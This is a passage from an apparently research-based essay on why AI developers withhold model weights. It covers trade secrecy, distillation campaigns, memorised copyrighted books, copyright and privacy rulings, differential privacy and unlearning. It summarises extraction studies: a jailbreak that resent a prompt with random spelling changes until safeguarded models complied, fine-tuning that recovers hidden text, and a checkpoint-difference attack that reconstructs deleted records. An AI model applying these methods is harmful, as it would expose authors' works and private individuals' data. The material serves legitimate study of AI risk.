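The width of GPT-3.5-turbo is a more doubtful trade secret. The US Act treats reverse engineering as a proper means, and the Directive lets people study and test a publicly available product unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A company can try to create such a duty in its terms of service, though how far this works is debatable. But a company that knew anyone could find the number for $200, and did nothing, would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it. This gave OpenAI and Google a plausible legal reason to change their APIs, beyond any commercial harm from the attack.

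Publishing a checkpoint ends its trade secret protection, and withdrawing the files later does not restore it. Once anyone can download the checkpoint, its contents are no longer secret, so they fail the first condition of the Directive and the equivalent part of the US test. A licence can still restrict what people do with the weights, but it does little to stop a competitor from reading the design and using the same ideas in its own model. Patent holders also have to publish, but they face less of this risk.

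But the law gives companies less reason for secrecy than this may suggest. It protects each piece of information separately, so a company that publishes one checkpoint keeps its rights in its training methods and its other models. A company can also give weights to an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement without publishing them, and the agreement itself is evidence that the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Trade-secret law therefore explains why companies do not put checkpoints on the internet better than it explains why they refuse auditors confidential access.

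### From the GPT-4 report to distillation

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing used in training, the data and the training method. As Carlini and colleagues note, the reasons OpenAI gave in the report were "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 that year.

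In 2026 the companies' complaints have been mostly about distillation. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mainly targeted Claude's skill in reasoning, coding and tool use.

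OpenAI also reported a campaign against its models in September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how users got the models to write out their protected reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers, which OpenAI does not show to customers. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 when OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July.

Anthropic and OpenAI present distillation as a danger to the public as well as to their business. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that distillation lets Chinese companies get around American limits on the sale of advanced chips. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, treats distillation as a safety and national security issue.

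There is good evidence that large-scale copying takes place. Anthropic traced some of the accounts through technical records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The evidence for individual accusations is sometimes weaker. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the central part of the July campaign but gave no technical evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out.

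It is harder to know how much the copiers gained, because none of the published figures separate the effect of distillation from the companies' own work. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues thought that distilling a commercial model would rarely be cheaper than training a new one. The three US agencies now believe that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper. Anthropic also thinks that these companies' rapid progress depends significantly on copying, but it makes this point while arguing for export controls.

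Distillation is a strong reason not to publish the weights of a current model, since companies that run thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's replies would certainly download Claude if they could. But keeping the design secret did not stop these companies, which copied Claude without knowing its width or anything else about its architecture. The defences that companies now describe, such as detecting suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, have nothing to do with design. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help to solve the problem.

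The argument about missing safeguards applies to any capable model with public weights, even one with no commercial value, so it should not count as evidence for the trade-secret barrier.

### How much the architecture is worth

Many companies publish the full architecture of strong models. According to Mozilla, the four best models on one widely used index of model ability in September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open-weight. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Competitors can study the design of any open-weight model, including some with around a trillion weights, and OpenAI has published the architecture of gpt-oss.

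If secret architectures kept closed models ahead, the gap would probably be larger. This evidence is weakened by distillation, because some of the companies behind the best open-weight models are accused of copying closed ones and might otherwise be further behind. But even if they did copy, they used architectures that anyone can now read, so published designs are evidently good enough to build a model close to the best. The closed companies' lead more likely comes from data, training methods and computing power, and a checkpoint reveals little about any of these.

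The commercial reason for withholding a current checkpoint is therefore almost entirely to protect the weights. Secrecy about architecture alone looks hard to justify, at least when it prevents readers from checking a safety result. A company may have a valuable design idea that nobody else has found, but outsiders cannot assess this, and the companies have offered no evidence for it.

### Whether the secret loses value with age

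OpenAI's conduct suggests that a model's design details are more sensitive while the model is in service. The company let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of retired models but not those of models still in service. MiniMax also favored current models in its distillation campaign against Anthropic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

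If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed models, a closed model that was the best in the world a year ago is now about eight months behind the best model anyone can download. A competitor would have little reason to use the older model.

xAI has tested this in practice, though only one of its two releases was a retired production model. It put out Grok-1 in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. But xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the file as the raw checkpoint from the end of pretraining in October 2023, before any fine-tuning for conversation. It was not the model that answered customers, and it could not be used to check a claim about that model's refusals.

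The second release is closer to what a safety researcher would want. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes him saying it had been the company's best model the year before and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. According to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, the files total roughly 500 gigabytes, and running the model takes eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. A university laboratory could obtain that hardware, but most individuals could not.

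xAI attached much stricter terms this time. Under the *Community License Agreement* for Grok 2, in the version that xAI (2025) updated in November 2025, people may use and modify the model for research, and for commercial purposes if they follow xAI's usage policy. They may not use the model or its outputs to train any other general-purpose AI model. xAI evidently thought that a model from the previous year could still help a competitor, or at least saw no reason to take the risk. The drafting is poor, however. A later clause puts no restrictions on any use of the outputs, which appears to contradict the ban on training with them.

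Grok 2's terms are workable for safety research, with some risk. They allow fine-tuning, so a researcher can test whether the model's safe behaviour survives further training. But the licence can be revoked, and the usage policy requires users to "respect guardrails", which might worry researchers who need to remove guardrails for their experiments.

The larger problem is that xAI did not release both the base and finished versions of either model. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the finished model's weights as available, but not the base weights, training data or training code. The other release contains only a base model. Researchers therefore cannot measure what xAI's safety training added to either model.

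### What delayed release would and would not solve

Waiting about a year to release the weights would answer most of the commercial objection, since by then they would be worth little as a product. It would do less to answer the objection about design, because developers carry ideas over from one model to the next. A company that still used the same architecture would reveal part of its current model by publishing the old one. A company might also build several products from the same base model and still be using that base long after retiring the first product. For such models, the delay would have to start when the base was retired. Both problems are real, but revealing the architecture is probably a minor one, since many good architectures are already public.

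Delaying a model's release does not make its hazardous knowledge less dangerous or remove private text stored in its weights. A company could reasonably refuse to release a retired model for either reason, but this would be a different argument from trade secrecy and would need different evidence.

Delay mainly hurts the people who want to check safety claims. They need the answer while the model is in use, and a checkpoint released a year later can only show whether the company's claim was true at the time. Even a late release is useful, though, because a company that knows outsiders will eventually test its results has a reason to report them carefully.

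For this to work, outsiders must be able to tell that the released file is the one the company tested. The company could publish a cryptographic hash with the original safety result. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Computing the hash takes very little time, and publishing it reveals nothing useful about the weights. When the company released the checkpoint, anyone could recompute the hash and compare the two. For a claim about what a safety technique achieved, the company would publish two hashes, one for the checkpoint just before the technique was applied and one for the checkpoint just after.

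## Books stored in model weights: the risk of exposing training data

A model that is too old to be worth stealing can still contain text that its developer had no right to share. Publishing a checkpoint may expose parts of other people's books or details about private individuals, which raises problems under copyright and privacy law.

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a definition of memorisation that many later papers use. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Successful extraction therefore proves memorisation, but a failed attempt does not rule it out, because a different method might have worked.

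### Extraction as a matter of probability

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The standard test of memorisation gives a model the first part of a training passage and records only whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely the exact continuation was. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

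*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Here *p₁* is the probability the model gives to the first correct token after the prefix, *p₂* is the probability it gives to the second correct token given the first, and so on. Even a model that gives every correct token a high probability will seldom reproduce a long passage exactly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90 per cent, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. For 100 such tokens, it is about 0.003 per cent. A high *p* for a long and distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

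A person who fails once can try again. If a model continues a prefix with the true passage with probability *p*, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in *n* tries is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the chance of getting a passage in one try, *p*, is 0.01, and someone tries 100 times. The chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is 63 per cent. With 300 tries it rises to 95 per cent. The average number of tries needed is 1/*p*. For a well-known sentence about "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues calculated that it would take fewer than three tries on average with one of Meta's first Llama models, and more than 62 with Microsoft's Phi 4.

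Someone who has the weights can read the probability of each token and calculate *p* for any passage in one quick pass through the model. A customer whose API returns only text has to estimate *p* by sampling repeatedly and counting the successes.

### Which books the open-weight models had memorised

Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its first Llama models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

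The table compares that Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book's text that a model reproduces exactly, in stretches of 50 tokens, with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
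| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By the formula above, someone who gave Llama 3.1 70B the right prefixes and tried each one 100 times would have at least a 63 per cent chance of getting any given stretch in the last column. Cooper and colleagues used a much easier method. They gave the model only the first line of the first chapter, and it wrote out nearly the whole book. They used beam search, which follows several of the most likely continuations at once and involves no randomness.

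These results make average extraction rates a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint. The average across Books3 is low because models memorise little of most books, but a single author whose book is well memorised could still sue.

The Pythia figures are more encouraging for anyone who wants to release a small model. Pythia's training data, a public collection called The Pile, includes Books3, yet the 12-billion-weight model memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*. Models generally memorise more when they are larger or are trained on the same text many times. Llama 3.1 70B is larger than Pythia and was trained on far more text, which probably included many copies and quotations of the book, so the table does not show how much each factor contributed.

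### Extraction from production models

The models in that study had no safeguards against copying. Companies train their production models to refuse requests for long passages from copyrighted books and often add filters that block such passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those safeguards worked on four closed models in August and September 2025.

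The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a crude jailbreak, sending the instruction repeatedly with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. Once a model had started, they kept asking it to go on. They then measured how much of the real book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches that matched almost word for word.

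| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and would not continue. The four figures can't be used to rank the models, because each model had different settings and the researchers report their best run for each. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text, although Claude reproduced almost all of two of the books.

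Ahmed and colleagues warned the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. During that time Claude 3.7 Sonnet became unavailable in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers do not claim that their warning was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning brings hidden text back

Safety training might remove memorised text from a model or only stop the model from writing it out. The difference matters for release because anyone can retrain a published checkpoint. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that much of the text remains in the model after safety training.

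The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each. They then fine-tuned three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1) to reproduce the excerpts from the summaries. In the main experiment, all the fine-tuning examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami. They then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors, with none of the original text except phrases that happened to be in the summaries.

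Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 per cent of the average test book, never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the models reproduced an average of about 49 per cent of books by other writers, and up to 85 to 90 per cent of some, with single stretches of more than 460 words.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, recovered about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels did. Fine-tuning on machine-written children's stories recovered almost no long passages. Unlike the synthetic stories, Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data, so Liu and colleagues think that fine-tuning on familiar books reconnects a model with text it had already stored.

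Their most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after instruction training. On the books they tested, the base model reproduced up to 92 per cent of the text. Instruction training cut this to between 10 and 25 per cent, but fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 50 and 80 per cent, so Meta's training had mostly hidden the text rather than removed it.

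Liu and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each summary and counted a word of the book as reproduced if any reply included it in a match of at least five words, so a headline score of 85 per cent does not mean that the model wrote out 85 per cent of a readable book. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, 77 per cent of the matching words were in stretches of only five to nine words, and about 6 per cent were in stretches of 50 words or more. Some books had far more long matches than average. For example, GPT-4o produced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

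The attack also needs a detailed summary of every page or two, which the researchers made from the books, so it is not a practical way to read *Coraline* for free. But the method is very effective at showing what is in the weights, which is what a court or a regulator would care about.

### How much a release adds to the leak

Closed models also leak training data. Researchers extracted a whole novel from Claude through an ordinary API, and two of the three models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned were closed models whose owners sell fine-tuning as a service. If outsiders can already get the text, withholding the weights protects less than companies might suggest.

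That is a good reply, but a release could still add to the risk. A company that hosts its own model can screen what the model writes. Google's filter stopped Gemini partway through several famous books and output the title of the book it had detected, which lowered some of Gemini's scores. A company can also refuse fine-tuning jobs, block an account that keeps requesting the next page, or retire the model. It can do none of this once people run the weights on their own machines, where they can repeat the attack as many times as they can afford to.

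Nobody has published a comparison of the same production model with and without these protections, so the size of the extra leak is unknown. It probably differs between books and private documents. A release does little practical harm to a bestseller, because pirated copies are easy to find and much easier to read. But the model might be the only place where a stranger could find a private letter or medical record that a web crawler picked up by accident.

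The risk also depends on which checkpoint a developer releases. If it releases a before-and-after pair and the earlier checkpoint is a raw pretrained model, people can extract memorised text from that checkpoint much more easily than from the finished one. If the pair comes from unlearning, comparing the two checkpoints can also help reveal what the developer removed. But a developer that applies a safety technique to Llama 3.1 and publishes the result exposes very little new text, because anyone can already download the original.

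A developer can measure much of this risk before release. It knows what it trained on, so it can calculate *p* for passages from the books and documents that worry it most, using little compute. The results from Llama 3.1 405B suggest that the developer should then fine-tune the model and repeat the test, because the first test can miss text that an instruction-trained checkpoint has memorized.

### Whether weights are copies: Munich and London

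Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so a developer's legal position depends partly on whether a model's weights count as a copy of the books the model can reproduce. If they do, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement, as Liu and colleagues note. These statements make it awkward for either company to cite stored text as a reason for keeping weights private.

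A German court rejected the companies' view in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT wrote out in reply to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o themselves contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was an act of reproduction. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), an international law firm, the court saw no need to settle how memorisation works in detail, because it was enough that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that someone could get them out. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the evidence included the probabilities of the tokens in the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%".

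OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that lets people copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis). *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted this for copies made while preparing the training data, but not for the training itself, because a lyric that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised that developers cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but left OpenAI to solve that problem. Filters may be enough to stop ChatGPT from displaying lyrics, but they would not help with a downloadable checkpoint.

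Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that in this ruling the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to text that a model memorized by accident, and that this undermines the exception for data mining. OpenAI has appealed, and the case was still before the Munich Higher Regional Court in July 2026. That month, the lower court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a compressed form that loses some detail. The Suno ruling is not final either, the German music site laut.de reports in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

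The High Court in London reached the opposite result a week before the first Munich ruling. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion is available for download. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model's weights are not an infringing copy and do not contain one. In her judgment, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

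The London judge's finding is weaker evidence about the technology than it looks, because Getty never argued that the weights contained its photographs. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, explains that Getty claimed it only had to show that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done so in the United Kingdom. The judge rejected this because an infringing copy has to be a copy. The Munich judges, however, had evidence that the model could reproduce specific lyrics. Liu and colleagues think the London court might well have decided differently with similar evidence.

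Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" in the legal question. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty then took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in the British statute, so the judges could decide it without settling whether a language model that recites a novel contains a copy of it.

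The London case also matters for release because copyright is territorial, so British law mostly covers what happens in Britain. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI's weights enter the country only when someone there downloads them. People who use the web version send requests to servers abroad, where the weights stay. If Getty wins its appeal, the downloadable model could infringe copyright while the hosted version of the same model does not. A developer that trained its model lawfully in the United States could lose much of the benefit of doing so by letting people elsewhere download it.

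### The EU's highest court and the United States

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot had used. According to Hong of Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that nobody could completely rule out memorisation, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

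On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union before they rule, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He still discussed the issue in case the judges disagree. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) covers the trained model under a heading that describes training as involving acts of reproduction. The judges do not have to follow his advice, and if they do, they will leave the status of weights open.

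American courts have concentrated on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In 2025, judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, partly because the authors had not shown that the models reproduced their books. Meta won even though it publishes the weights of its Llama models. But as the law firm Taylor Wessing observes, the judge did not consider whether the weights themselves were copies. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending in the United States, and authors in later cases can now use the extraction studies as evidence.

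In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this an unsatisfying policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these disputes, and has said that he had no clients as of July 2026.) Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

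If the test is how easily text can be extracted, a model could be lawful before release and an infringing copy afterward, once its filters and refusals are removed. Extraction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a jailbreak and many requests, while Llama 3.1 70B needed one line and a standard search method. No US court has ruled on this. Cooper and colleagues think the fair use analysis is different for open-weight models, because the developer gives the stored text to other people rather than only using it internally. They add that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. A company could delete a closed model under such an order, but a court could not recover a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

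Copyright is therefore a barrier to releasing weights, but its strength varies. The best evidence that weights store books concerns large models and famous books, and the law is unsettled in every country discussed here. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released models shown to contain copyrighted text and have continued to do business. Keeping weights private does not remove the risk, since GEMA won a case over a closed model. But releasing them lets authors sue in more countries, gives them simpler evidence, and leaves the company unable to correct the problem afterwards.

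### Personal data in a model

Memorised personal data raises a similar issue under privacy law. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each passage in their examples came from a single document in the training data, so a model can expose text that appears in only one document, although repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

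Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU countries, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to an anonymous model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the Board declined to treat all models as anonymous and advised regulators to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of getting such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

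Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which makes the standard harder to meet for a published checkpoint. The Board contrasted a model that only a company's employees can use with one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods, and accepted that regulators may expect more testing of the public one. After the work of Liu and colleagues, a regulator could reasonably count fine-tuning among the likely methods. A model that qualifies as anonymous on a company's servers might therefore lose that status when it is released.

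The Board's approach looks more consistent with the extraction evidence than the earlier position of Hamburg's data protection authority. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the authority argued that language models store no personal data because they hold only fragments of words and the statistical relations between them. But a model that can recite a person's address has stored it in some form.

A developer needs a legal basis to distribute a model that is not anonymous. Distribution also makes it harder to comply when people ask the company to erase their data, because the company can retrain or filter a model on its own servers but cannot change copies that others hold. The Board noted that regulators may, in serious cases, order a developer to delete a model that it developed unlawfully.

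The Board's opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood, so a developer cannot be certain in advance that its tests will be enough. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that any particular checkpoint contains private data. A company that cites privacy for withholding weights could at least publish the results of its own extraction tests.

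### Differential privacy

Developers can also train a model so that no single document has much effect on it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Imagine two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra example. A training method *M*, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if for every possible set of results *S*:

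*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ*

The left side is the probability of getting one of those results from the first set of data. The right side limits how far that probability can exceed the probability for the other set. A smaller ε (epsilon) means better privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without a certain letter has a one in a billion chance of revealing the phone number in that letter by luck. If ε is 2, then e² is about 7.4, so adding the letter to the training data can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

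The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, which makes it unusually well suited to release. Unlike an output filter, it keeps its full strength whatever people later do with the weights, including fine-tuning them or running millions of queries, unless they bring in the private text from somewhere else.

The standard training procedure, which Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google described in 2016, changes how a model learns from each example. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each weight to make better predictions. The private version works like this:

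1. Choose a batch of training examples at random.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length is more than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to that length.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to *C*.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.

In a model with two weights and a gradient length limit of 1, an unusual document might produce the gradient (6, 8), which has a length of 10. Clipping divides both numbers by 10, giving (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, the most any document can contribute. The noise then makes it difficult to tell whether the document was in the batch. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise partly cancels out.

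Noise also makes learning less efficient. Developers compensate with very large batches, which spread the same amount of noise over more examples, but training a model of a given quality then takes more computing power.

### VaultGemma: what the guarantee costs

Google used this procedure to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it released in September 2025. At the time, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google divided the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and used batches of about half a million sequences. The guarantee for each sequence has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion).

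To test for memorisation, Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from documents in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they also counted approximate matches.

VaultGemma is much less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Random guessing |
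|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68% | 74% | 50% |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 52% | 73% | 25% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 26% | 38% | 25% |
| Completing a description of events (HellaSwag) | 39% | 62% | 25% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | About 0% |

Google judged VaultGemma about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in design and other aspects of training. But it plausibly greatly reduced VaultGemma's general knowledge, since it prevents a model from learning facts that appear in only a few documents.

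The guarantee is much weaker for a bestselling book than for a private letter that appears once, because it covers one sequence at a time. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words and fills roughly 100 sequences. For a group of *k* sequences, the factor in the guarantee grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With an ε of 2, the factor is 7.4 for one sequence and 55 for two. For 100 sequences it has 87 digits, which is too large for the guarantee to mean anything. The same problem applies to a single paragraph that appears on a hundred websites. Google's test is reassuring about repeated text, but it used only prompts and did not include the kind of fine-tuning that made other models reproduce books.

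A developer could extend the guarantee by treating a whole book as one example, or by removing duplicates before training. The first approach would require more noise or more data for the same ε, and would probably reduce the model's ability further. Removing duplicates is less demanding and useful with or without differential privacy, but it comes with no guarantee.

Differential privacy doesn't help with a checkpoint that already exists, because it has to be in place from the start of pretraining. A company that adds it only during fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. To release a differentially private version of Claude or GPT, a company would have to train a new model at great expense, and the result would be a substitute with different weights and weaker abilities. VaultGemma, for example, scores barely above chance on harder school science, so it would be a poor model for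 testing whether an unlearning method removes expert knowledge of biology, since it would have very little of that knowledge.

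## Comparing checkpoints before and after unlearning: how the removed data can leak

The clearest evidence that a developer has made a model unlearn a document is a pair of checkpoints from before and after, because outsiders can confirm that the earlier model contained information from the document and that the later one does not. But comparing the checkpoints can also help someone reconstruct the document, because they differ due to what the developer removed. Similarly, if a person asks to be left out of the new edition of a phone book, anyone with both editions can find that person's number by comparing them.

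The checkpoints from before and after unlearning are valuable evidence partly because together they show what unlearning changed inside the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared the activations of models before and after unlearning and measured how much information about the removed data they still shared. When they shared more, the later model tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. An auditor needs both checkpoints to make this measurement.

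### Exact unlearning

Most unlearning methods are approximate. They adjust the finished model's weights, for example by training it to assign a lower probability to the unwanted text. This takes little compute, but Che and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning often undoes it.

Exact unlearning means discarding the model and training a new one without the unwanted data. The new model's weights cannot hold any trace of the data unless other training documents repeat the same text. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the goal of all unlearning as a model that is equivalent to one retrained without the data, or at least behaves like it. Exact unlearning produces that retrained model, so researchers treat it as the standard for judging methods that require less computation.

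Retraining is also very expensive, costing about as much as the original training. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to reduce the cost, called SISA training, in which the developer splits the data into shards and retrains only the part of the system that used the affected shard.

The guarantee covers only the new model. In *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when an outsider also has the old model. They later presented the work at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

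An outsider can get both checkpoints even if the developer never meant to publish a pair. Suppose a company releases a model's weights, and a patient then asks the company to delete her records. The company retrains the model without them and releases the new weights. Anyone who kept the old weights can download the new ones and have both checkpoints.

### How the comparison recovers deleted text

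The attacker in this study knows the start of a deleted passage, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and wants to recover the rest. The simplest attack is to prompt the model from before unlearning with the start and let it continue. Wu and colleagues improve on this by using the model from after unlearning to work out which predictions depended on the deleted text.

They treat unlearning as fine-tuning in reverse. If someone fine-tuned the later model on the deleted text, it would gradually turn into something like the earlier model. The earlier model's predictions should therefore be roughly a blend of the later model's predictions and those of an imaginary model that knows only the deleted text:

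*p_before ∝ p_after^(1−λ) × q^λ*

Here *p_before* and *p_after* are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token, and *q* is the probability that the imaginary model would give it. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is higher if the earlier model learned the deleted text more thoroughly. The attacker wants *q*. Rearranging the formula gives, apart from a constant that does not affect which token comes first:

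*log q = log p_after + w × (log p_before − log p_after)*

The guidance scale *w* equals 1/*λ*. If *w* is 1, the result is the earlier model's prediction. A larger *w* exaggerates the difference between the two models.

Suppose a deleted record mentions a latex allergy, and the attacker has the text up to "allergic to". With invented numbers and a *w* of 2, the calculation comes out like this:

| Next word | Earlier model | Later model | Combined |
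|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| latex | 40% | 10% | 78% |
| peanuts | 10% | 30% | 2% |

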